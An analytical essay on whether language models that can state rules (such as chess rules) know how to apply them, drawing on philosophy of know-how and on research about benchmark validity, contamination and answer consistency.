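A language model that moves a bishop through a pawn will usually state, if asked, that bishops cannot jump over other pieces. If knowing how to play chess means knowing facts about chess, the model may seem to know how to play, and its illegal moves need some other explanation. But a perfect explanation of chess is poor evidence that a model can play if stating the rules is a separate ability.

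### Know-how as knowledge of facts

Philosophers call the view that know-how is knowledge of facts intellectualism. Stanley and Williamson's version, from 2001, also says how one must know the fact:

A person knows how to do something if and only if, for some way of doing it, she knows under a practical mode of presentation that it is a way for her to do it.

Without the last condition, the definition would be too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of someone who watches a swimmer while an instructor points and says, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The onlooker now knows that this is a way he could swim, but he would still drown if someone threw him into the pool.

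A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man may see in a mirror that somebody has soup on his chin without realising that he is looking at himself. He reaches for a napkin only when he thinks of that person as himself. Intellectualists say that the swimmer and the onlooker likewise know the same fact, but that only the swimmer thinks of it in a practical way, which lets her act on it.

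Suppose a model recites the rules of chess and knows the facts it states, but breaks the rules in play. It then knows, of some way to move bishops, that this is a way for it to move them. Intellectualists can deny that it knows how to move bishops only by saying that it does not know this under a practical mode of presentation. But our main reason for thinking so is that it moves them illegally, and anyone who equates know-how with ability would cite the same evidence. Critics such as John Koethe suspect that the practical mode of presentation is just know-how under another name.

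Stanley later considered doing without it, on the grounds that the onlooker may know only how he could swim after training, whereas know-how requires knowing how he can swim in his present physical state. Ephraim Glick replied with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who forgets how she swims. Her body has not changed, and a recording of yesterday's swim shows her how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown. A language model could easily be in Mary's position. We could show it a faultless chess game that it played yesterday with the same weights and tell it truthfully that it can play this way, yet its next bishop move might still be illegal.

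Carlotta Pavese instead tries to explain the practical mode. She compares it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can carry out. Someone who thinks of a task in this way has instructions she can follow, so she can do the task. This makes the condition much clearer, but it also means that practical knowledge implies ability. Pavese's intellectualist and Ryle would therefore agree that a model that cannot keep its bishop moves legal does not know how to move bishops, however well it recites the rules.

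Ryle also argued, adapting a puzzle by Lewis Carroll, that extra facts would not help. In a chess version of his argument, a pupil accepts that bishops cannot pass through pieces and that a pawn stands between g2 and d5, but does not see that the bishop on g2 cannot move to d5. The teacher adds that if both statements are true, the move is illegal. The pupil accepts this too but still does not see that the move is illegal, and the teacher could go on adding statements for ever. Ryle concluded that we show knowledge of a rule in "performances which conform to the rule, not in theoretical citations of it". An intellectualist can reply that such a pupil does not understand the word "if". This seems right, but it implies that understanding a statement involves being ready to do something with it, so producing the sentence cannot be enough.

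### Coaches who cannot play and players who cannot explain

The standard case for intellectualism is the retired ski instructor who can still teach but can no longer ski. She seems to know how to ski because she still knows the relevant facts. The standard case against it is the performer who cannot explain what she does, such as Ryle's chess learner who has forgotten how to state the rules.

Players who cannot state the rules are less of a problem for intellectualists than they seem. Carl Ginet pointed out that people leaving a room act on their knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, without putting it into words, even to themselves. A chess player may likewise know how bishops move without being able to say it. So neither intellectualists nor their opponents have to hold that a player must be able to state the rules.

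Comparing a model that breaks the rules of chess to the ski instructor, who knows how to ski but cannot do it, is a weak defence of the model. The instructor's bad knees prevent her from doing what she can describe, but a model only has to name a move. Anyone who could correctly say, in every position, which moves are legal could also play legal chess by naming one of them.

"Knowing the rules" of chess can mean two things. One is being able to state them in general terms, for example that bishops move diagonally and cannot jump. This is useful for teaching, but someone can play well without it. The other is being able to tell whether a particular bishop can reach a particular square. This is part of knowing how to play, whether a player shows it by moving or by answering a question.

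### Knowing facts as a kind of know-how

Some philosophers reverse intellectualism and hold that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how. Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, argue that to know a fact is to know how to represent the fact, ground the representation in it, use the representation to guide action when needed, and store traces of it.

On this view, knowing that bishops cannot jump partly consists in being able to use the rule when choosing a move. A model that cannot do this does not fully know the rule, though it may know it to some degree. Ryle thought that people can partly know how to do something but never partly know a fact. But if knowing a fact is know-how, it should come in degrees too, and a model that uses a rule in explanations but only sometimes in play could partly know it.

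Piccinini and Hetherington do not apply their account to language models. They base it on how nervous systems build internal models of the world through constant feedback, and they limit it to the ordinary empirical knowledge that most animals have. On their account, an agent first has implicit knowledge, which guides action, and can express it only after acquiring language. Language models start with language, so it would not be very surprising if some of them could state a rule before they could use it, something people seldom do with the rules of a game.

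### Models that define better than they apply

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models fail to apply concepts they can define. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then produced words that did not rhyme. When asked about its own lines, it seemed to recognise that they did not rhyme.

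Their argument starts from the observation that people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Let an interpretation f of a concept label each relevant piece of text as fitting the concept or not. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which

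if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who gets everything in S right has understood the concept. A model that gets everything in S right but still misinterprets the concept has potemkin understanding, a term taken from the legend of Potemkin's fake villages.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined.

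| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 28% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

They report the first figure as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing would score 1.

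The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticises the doubling for making the results harder to interpret. Its author also objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that nobody gave the tasks to people for comparison. The material on bias was also odd, since it came from 40 texts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Even so, the author accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and doubts that people would make as many mistakes.

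Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too weak a test. In their simulation, a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone, and its performance on further examples improved only modestly. They also give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But selected striking failures do not show how often people would fail, which matters most for the generation task. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet could not write one in regular iambic pentameter, but we would not conclude that they do not know what a sonnet is.

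The formal definition also doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstandings. If f simply records a model's answers, one miscounted syllable makes f differ from f*, so an expert who slipped once would have potemkin understanding. The error rates are too high for slips to explain all the errors, but they include both slips and real misunderstandings.

### Whether reasoning closes the gap

DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the seven models trained to reason at length before answering, so comparing it with DeepSeek-V3 gives a first idea of whether reasoning helps. The last row comes from a separate test, in which a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. Figures that were originally doubled are halved in the table.

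| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified wrongly | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Generated wrongly | 38% | 39% |
| Edited wrongly | 36% | 52% |
| Disagreed with its own example | 6.5% | 2% |

Reasoning seems to have made the model more consistent with itself but not better at applying the concepts. Both models are old, and one pair is too few to generalise from.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a much simpler rule on newer models. A model is given shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", which together put people in a line, and must determine whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. In a reworded version of the same problem, some statements take the form "Bob is behind Amy". The rule is the same for four names as for 1,024, so Jiang and Zhai hold that a model competent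 in it must answer both versions correctly at every size.

GPT-4.1 did not. With 1,024 names it got 77.5 per cent of the original problems right, but it answered both versions correctly only 56.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the main study, did far better when it reasoned first:

| Reasoning effort | Up to 1,024 names, original | Up to 1,024 names, reworded | 2,048 names, original | 2,048 names, reworded |
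|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

The longest problems also presented the statements differently, so their length may not have caused the drop. Jiang and Zhai conclude that reasoning extends the range over which a model succeeds but does not establish competence.

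Their standard for competence is very strict. They take the distinction between competence and performance from Chomsky, but he drew it partly so that lapses of memory and attention would not count against a speaker's knowledge of her language. A person who had to sort 2,047 statements in her head would certainly make mistakes, and we would not conclude from them that she didn't know what "behind" means. The results for Qwen3.5-27B support a more lenient standard. With reasoning switched on, at least 99.6 per cent of the answers it finished were correct in each version. When the problems it ran out of room to finish are counted as wrong, its scores drop to 87.0 per cent on the originals and 79.1 per cent on the reworded ones.

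Most of these problems test whether a model applies a rule, not whether it can also state it. Jiang and Zhai come closest to testing both with a set of problems that use made-up words for directions, where the prompt states that one word is the converse of the other. Accuracy on these problems was only 54.6 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Being given the rule was evidently not enough for these models, but they were answering with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. We do not know how GPT-5.4 would do at high reasoning effort.

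For the latest models, chess is still the best evidence of a gap between stating rules and applying them. Claude Fable 5.2 breaks a rule about once in 55 moves even at high reasoning effort, though it can almost certainly state the rules. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed a great deal in reasoning models but not closed.

### Why a model might break a rule it can state

One explanation is that the model is reciting. Its training data contain many explanations of how bishops move, and it could learn to reproduce them separately from learning to choose moves. Alternatively, the model may know the rule and be able to apply it, but fail to do so, like someone who knows that a colleague is on holiday and walks to the colleague's office anyway. Or it may apply the rule correctly to the wrong position, because it has lost track of where the pieces are.

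The three explanations predict different results if we let the model write out the position before it moves, or ask it afterwards to judge its own move:

| Explanation | The model writes out the position first | The model judges its own move afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | It writes the position correctly and still breaks the rule | It approves many of its illegal moves |
| Unused knowledge | It still breaks the rule unless something prompts it to check | It rejects most of its illegal moves |
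| Losing track | Its errors mostly stop, provided it writes the position correctly | It approves them from memory, but rejects them when shown the true position |

The judging test should include legal moves as well, since a model that rejected everything would otherwise appear to know the rules.

An intellectualist would describe the three cases differently. A model that only recites the rules knows some sentences but perhaps no facts about chess. A model that doesn't use its knowledge knows the facts, but doesn't know them in the practical way, or doesn't do so reliably. A model that has lost track of the position may know in every sense how bishops move and only not know where the pawn is.

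GPT-4o seems not to have used what it knew about rhyme, since it wrote the bad lines and then appeared to recognise that they did not rhyme. In Mancoridis and colleagues' test of self-consistency, GPT-4o disagreed with its own examples 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 per cent. In some of these cases the example may have been good and the later judgement wrong, which would not show that the model had known better. Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with itself less than 5 per cent of the time, although it got 41 per cent of the generation tasks wrong. That looks more like a stable misunderstanding or mere recitation, but the two tests asked for different examples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

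Reasoning models did worse on a second test of self-consistency. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. They also had each model write slightly wrong answers, so that it could not do well by approving everything. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had disagreed with its own examples only 1.5 per cent of the time, gave an unexpected grade 33 per cent of the time. It may often have missed the small mistakes it had planted, or failed to plant any. Either would be a failure, but not obviously a failure to apply a concept it could define.

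In chess, all three explanations are probably partly true. Kimi K2 sometimes lost track of the position, and its notes had several pieces on the wrong squares. When its notes were right but its move was impossible, losing track cannot be the explanation, and we would need to ask it about the move to decide between recitation and unused knowledge. The large gains from reasoning count against recitation as a general account of recent models. If a model's statements about the rules had no connection with its choices, writing out more of them before choosing should not help so much.

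### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, take a position between the claim that language models know what we know and the claim that they know nothing. They credit the models with instrumental knowledge, which they define by a system's abilities to perform tasks across relevant domains. They contrast this with worldly knowledge, which a person has when she grasps a fact by using a world model, a mental representation that preserves the structure of the things it represents. For example, she can imagine how a ball and a box would move and work out that it is easier to balance the ball on the box than the box on the ball.

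They think models acquire instrumental knowledge because predicting text often requires working out what task it belongs to. For example, a summary usually follows "TL;DR". With this knowledge, a model may succeed in common cases and fail in rare ones. GPT-4 gave the right answer about the ball and the box in all ten trials. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, eight of its ten answers were wrong, giving balancing the cube on the sphere as the easier task.

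This fits a model that explains chess well but plays it badly, since explaining and playing are different tasks and it may have learned only one. But if we define knowledge by abilities, saying that a model has instrumental knowledge of explaining chess adds little to saying that it explains chess well. The proposal also predicts that such knowledge will fail where the wording is unusual, which is more useful. Jiang and Zhai's results only partly fit this prediction. Models failed with made-up words for directions, but Qwen3.5-27B solved 87.1 per cent of the problems with made-up comparatives, so unfamiliar wording cannot be the whole explanation.

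Yildirim and Paul also allow that instrumental knowledge can include some worldly knowledge. Their best evidence is the representation of the board that researchers found in Othello-GPT, but they warn that the network was trained on over a million examples of a very small world. Because world models take a lot of computation, Yildirim and Paul expect language models to acquire only as much of one as their common tasks require. A chess model might then represent the board well enough for ordinary games but make mistakes in unusual positions.

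Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the whole proposal. They think language models are tools, like a map, which does not know the way home, or an abacus, which is not clever at arithmetic. In their view, the people who make and use these tools have the knowledge. They also distinguish predicting from understanding. Someone who sees coloured light on a wall repeatedly turn green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces it, or what would change the sequence. They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", because psychologists use it for what people and animals learn from the effects of their own actions.

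Their complaint about the name is fair. The comparison with maps is less persuasive as an objection to practical abilities, since Stockfish is also a tool people built for their own purposes, yet it can certainly play chess. At most, the comparison shows that we should not call such abilities knowledge, which would be a reason to ask whether a model can play rather than whether it knows how to.

The argument about prediction works best against a model that has only learned to continue text. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use them to adapt what they do. A model that learns during training which of its moves win games, or that tries another move after the harness rejects one, meets at least part of this definition. Goddu and colleagues would reply that winning matters only to us, because models perform our tasks and have none of their own.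 That may be a good reason to deny that a model cares about the game, but the model could still learn what its moves lead to.

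## What a benchmark score can stand in for

Most people who want to know what a language model can do look up its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, rather than test the model themselves. The score sums up the model's behaviour on those tasks in one number, but people use it to support much broader claims, for example that the model can reason or play chess. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability people use it to measure.

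### From a score to an ability

Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 chess puzzles, and someone concludes that it can play chess and should coach beginners. The conclusion depends on a chain of claims, each of which could be false even if the one before it is true.

| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The model solved 80% of these puzzles | Mistakes in the marking |
| It would solve about 80% of new puzzles of the same kind | Contamination, or too few puzzles |
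| It would do well in chess positions of every kind | Narrow sampling, or a shortcut that works only on puzzles like these |
| It can play chess | Parts of the ability that single positions do not test, such as keeping to the rules for a whole game |
| It would coach beginners well | A mismatch between the test and the use |

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide arguments from benchmark scores in a similar way and state conditions for each step. The step to new puzzles is ordinary statistics. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model f has an average error on the n tested puzzles of

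(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a position and yᵢ its solution. This is a good estimate of the error we should expect on the whole population of such puzzles if the testers drew enough of them at random and the puzzles had no influence on the model. With 1,000 puzzles and a score of 80 per cent, the luck of the draw adds an uncertainty of about 2.5 points either way.

Contamination means that the test influenced the model, usually because its training data contained some of the items. A model that has seen a puzzle with its solution may just repeat the solution. A popular benchmark can also influence models gradually, because researchers keep the methods that do well on it. Benjamin Recht and colleagues looked for this effect in ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, by collecting a new set of photographs in the same way. Programs did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new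 set, but their ranking stayed the same. The gap was smaller for more recent programs, so they attributed it to small differences in how they had collected the photographs rather than to years of adaptation to the old set.

New items from the same source can expose contamination but not shortcuts. The system that relied on rulers to classify skin growths would have done equally well on new photographs from the same clinics, which would have had rulers in the same places. To catch a shortcut, testers need items on which it gives the wrong answer. Zimmerman and colleagues designed their invented languages for this purpose, because testers cannot tell from a plausible output which process produced it.

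The scoring rule can also be at fault. ImageNet gives each photograph one official label, although about a fifth of them could reasonably have several, and it allows each program five guesses. A program that answers "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Another program that names two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no marks, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

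### How often benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers support the claims they base on benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences, and narrowed them down using keywords, a language model and human judgement. A team of 29 experts then examined the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

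| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered concepts that people define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. Sampling was often poor too. In 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks, all the items came from easily available data, and in another 27.0 per cent some did. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle harder numbers.

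These figures show how often evidence is missing, not how often benchmarks are invalid, since a test can be a good measure even if nobody has defended it. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its judgements are fairly rough. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics word problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time, since models did much worse on newly written problems of the same sort. They are more doubtful that GSM8K scores measure logical reasoning.

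### What makes a test valid

On this verdict, the same test supports one conclusion but not another. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane built a general theory on this idea, the argument-based account of validity, which holds that validity is a property of the interpretations and uses of scores rather than of tests. To defend an interpretation, a researcher states the conclusion exactly, lists the conditions under which the score would support it, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compares the steps of the argument to the spans of a bridge, because the whole fails if any one of them does.

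Psychologists have two other influential accounts of construct validity. A construct is an attribute, such as reasoning ability, that nobody can measure directly.

| Account | What makes a test valid | Applied to chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Network account (Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, 1955) | Its scores relate to other measurements as a theory of the construct predicts | Puzzle scores rise with results in games and with scores on endgame tests, but not with spelling |
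| Argument-based account (Messick, 1989, and Kane) | Evidence supports each step from the score to a particular conclusion | Someone has good evidence for every step from solving puzzles to coaching beginners |
| Causal account (Denny Borsboom, 2004) | The attribute exists, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Models really differ in chess ability, and this is why their puzzle scores differ |

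The network account defines a construct by its relations to other constructs and to observable results. Cronbach and Meehl called the whole set of relations a nomological network. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this is the best account for testing language models. He thinks the causal account requires too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Research on model internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a fact about Paris. He objects that the argument-based account does little to clarify what a construct such as reasoning is, so people may argue carefully about scores without having settled what they are measuring.

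Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to design the network before the benchmark. For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a broad capability made up of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and relates it to other capabilities, such as working memory. Researchers would test each task separately, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check that this score rises and falls with the score for working memory but is unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the pattern does not appear, either the tests or the theory could be wrong, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

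Defenders of the argument-based account can reply, with good reason, that a theory of the construct can itself be one of the conditions in the argument, as Freiesleben and Zezulka had already pointed out. Anyone who concludes from a score that a model can reason must then supply a theory of what reasoning is and how it relates to other constructs, along with test items that represent the observations the theory predicts. Freiesleben grants that the accounts may complement one another and that Kane himself thought claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about where to start.

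The better starting point probably depends on the ability. Chess has public rules and a definite result, so we can describe the full range of situations a player must handle without a theory that relates chess to memory. The causal account is also easier to give for chess than for reasoning, since Karvonen's edits showed that changing one model's internal representation of the board changes its moves. Reasoning has no agreed set of rules, so without a theory it is hard to say whether a set of logic puzzles covers too little of it or includes things that do not belong. But borrowing the theory from human psychology is risky. People who solve chess puzzles well have usually played many games, so a network based on people would closely link solving puzzles to playing full games. That link may not hold for a model, because developers can train it on puzzles alone.

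### Looking for abilities in a table of scores

If an ability is defined partly by correlations between test scores, we can look for those correlations across many models. Two mathematics tests should rank models in roughly the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography test, which is discriminant validity. This is hard to check in language models because bigger models do better at almost everything, so nearly all scores correlate and the effect of model size can be mistaken for a general ability.

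Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate the two with what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. In simplified form,

c = w · log(n) + u

s = L · c + e.

Here n is the number of weights in a language model, and c lists the levels of its capabilities, which nobody observes directly. The numbers in w express how strongly each capability grows with size, and u is the part of c that size does not explain. The scores s depend on the capabilities through L, which records how much each task relies on each capability, and e contains errors specific to one task, such as those caused by confusing instructions. Kearns first transforms the scores to account for guessing and for their S-shaped rise as models improve.

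Kearns fitted the structured model to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In a standard analysis, without size or the S-shaped curve, a single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. The curve seems to explain most of this difference, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Kearns suggests, however, that the dominant factor in the standard analysis was largely a stand-in for size. All three factors in the structured model still rose with size.

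The structured model did better on measures that balance fit against complexity, though not on fit alone. Kearns also tested whether the capabilities it found could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. These predictions had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The advantage over the earlier method could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

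Even a clearer result would not establish that the factors are abilities. The analysis finds groups of tasks on which the same models do well, but a person has to decide what to call each group. It also detects only abilities that vary between models. If every model could play chess equally well, chess ability would produce no correlations, and the method could not detect it.

### A puzzle solver that may not play chess

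Several groups have trained language models on chess and offered high puzzle scores as evidence of broader ability. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) tests this argument with KinGPT, a model with 25 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of competing models. Its training data contain only positions paired with the best move, with no explanations or game records. Tang trained three versions and tested them on 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves, for a total of 600 moves.

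| Model | Training data | Best moves found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Chimera | 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 13.3 million positions from puzzles | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 54,681 positions from games between engines | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | Games, puzzles, commentary and chess websites | 27.9% | 83.7% |

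KinGPT-Chimera also found the right first move in 70.3 per cent of puzzles on 20 themes, many of them basic motifs such as forks and pins. C1-4B, a four-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to reason about chess, scored 53.6 per cent. C1-4B's makers had not published their puzzles, so Tang drew new ones on the same themes.

We can still infer from KinGPT's score that it would succeed on new puzzles of the same kind. Tang kept the test positions out of the training data, so KinGPT cannot have memorised the answers. Some training positions may have been very similar to test positions, since one extra pawn in a corner is enough to make a position count as different. Even so, it is fair to say that KinGPT can solve beginners' mating puzzles.

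A high score on chess puzzles does not by itself show that a model has learned anything about the rest of the game. A puzzle has a strong move to find by design, but most positions in a game have no forced win, and a player who always looks for one will often go wrong. KinGPT got its puzzle score after training only on puzzles.

Tang describes KinGPT as unable to generalise beyond puzzles. This may well be true, but Tang tested it only on puzzles. The failure of KinGPT-Beaver shows at most that training on games does not help with puzzles. It is weak evidence even of that, because KinGPT-Woodpecker had 244 times as many positions to learn from. To find out whether KinGPT can generalise beyond puzzles, one would have to give it quiet positions from the middle of games, or have it play whole games as LLM CHESS does.

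The results also do not show that ChessGPT and C1-4B lack a broader ability. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained models. KinGPT shows that pattern-matching could explain them, but not that it does. A pocket calculator beats mathematicians at multiplication, and we do not infer that mathematicians work like calculators. The puzzle scores do not settle whether these models can play chess, so their makers need other evidence that they can.

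Another of Tang's results shows why a score needs a baseline. RedPajama, a general language model without special chess training, found the best move 1.2 per cent of the time. Its score rose to 21.2 per cent when it had up to ten tries and program feedback on what was wrong with each rejected move. But the feedback also listed the legal moves. In a position with 40 legal moves and one right answer, nine different random picks from the list would include the answer 22.5 per cent of the time. We would therefore expect about the same improvement from a model that had no chess ability and guessed from the list.

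### Right once and right every time

The number of tries also matters when we want to know whether a model succeeds every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in each family differ in details such as names or layout but are meant to require the same skill and be equally difficult.

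Each model answered every question six times. From c correct answers out of six, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random would all be correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. A model with five correct answers has a single-try score of 83 per cent, but its chance of four correct answers in a row is only 5/15, or 33 per cent. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The five best models got between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent on this stricter measure.

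| Model | Single try | All four tries at one question | At least one of 16 tries in a family | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The single-try score predicts what share of similar questions a model will get right. At least one success in 16 tries shows only that success is possible. On Harding and Sharadin's account, an ability requires reliable success under some set of conditions, so the last column comes closest to measuring ability in their sense. Even this column counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, and its score would have been 67.4 per cent if refusals had counted as correct.

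Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. This is too generous, since a model that always failed one of the four questions and always solved the other three would also solve every family at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to behave much like that. If its errors had been independent and occurred at the rate in the first column, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70 per cent of families. It reached 92.4 per cent because nearly all its errors came from about 11 questions that it hardly ever answered correctly.

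Whether such a blind spot shows that an ability is missing depends on what is special about the question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. There were 78 wrong answers to that question and 11 to the other three combined. The question may contain an unnoticed difficulty, in which case the family does not test a single skill. Objects that overlap or hide one another contributed to about a sixth of the failures across the benchmark. A model that miscounts objects only when they overlap can still count, within limits that we can state.

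Extra reasoning helps to distinguish a missing ability from an obstacle to using it. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, its score on all 16 tries rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent for mathematical and rule-based tasks, so too little reasoning had been the main obstacle there. For vision tasks, the score rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent.

Nobody has measured people's consistency in the same way, so it is unclear whether a model's score of 63 per cent is below what a person would manage. Kelly and colleagues gave people only the original question in each family, once, and 90.8 per cent of their answers were correct. If a person made errors independently at that rate, they would get 16 right in a row only 21 per cent of the time. Most people would presumably do better, because their errors would also cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one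 of their trial models had got wrong, so the models' scores are not estimates of their consistency on everyday requests.

### When predicted success is enough

Many people who consult benchmarks do not care what it means to have an ability. An energy company that relies on forecasts of wind and sunshine wants to know which weather model will be most accurate next month. It can decide how much backup power to arrange without knowing whether the model understands the weather. If the test resembles next month's forecasts and the model has not seen the answers, the company can learn what it needs to know about accuracy from the score. It must still work out how much each kind of error would cost.

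Similarly, a website that wanted a small, fast program to suggest answers to beginners' chess puzzles could choose KinGPT because of its score. Neither the dispute about whether KinGPT really plays chess nor Kripke's sceptical argument would affect that choice.

Comparisons between models are often more reliable than the scores themselves. Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 image classifiers on several other sets of images and found that they ranked in nearly the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which classifiers are better, but not about how often a classifier will be right elsewhere. A ranking is usually enough for researchers who want to know whether a new method is an improvement. It is less useful to a hospital, since the best of several classifiers may still make too many mistakes.

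Buyers also need different scores for different uses. Someone who checks every answer can work with a model that has a good single-try score, but a buyer who leaves a model to carry out hundreds of steps unattended needs it to succeed nearly every time and should look at a measure such as success on all 16 tries.

A benchmark score predicts performance less reliably the more the use differs from the test. People use general-purpose models for thousands of tasks that no benchmark contains, and they talk about abilities largely to predict how a model will do on those tasks. Someone who says that a model can play chess is predicting that it will cope with odd openings, long endgames and opponents who play badly on purpose. A score on chess puzzles does not support that prediction, though someone who only needs puzzles solved does not have to make it.
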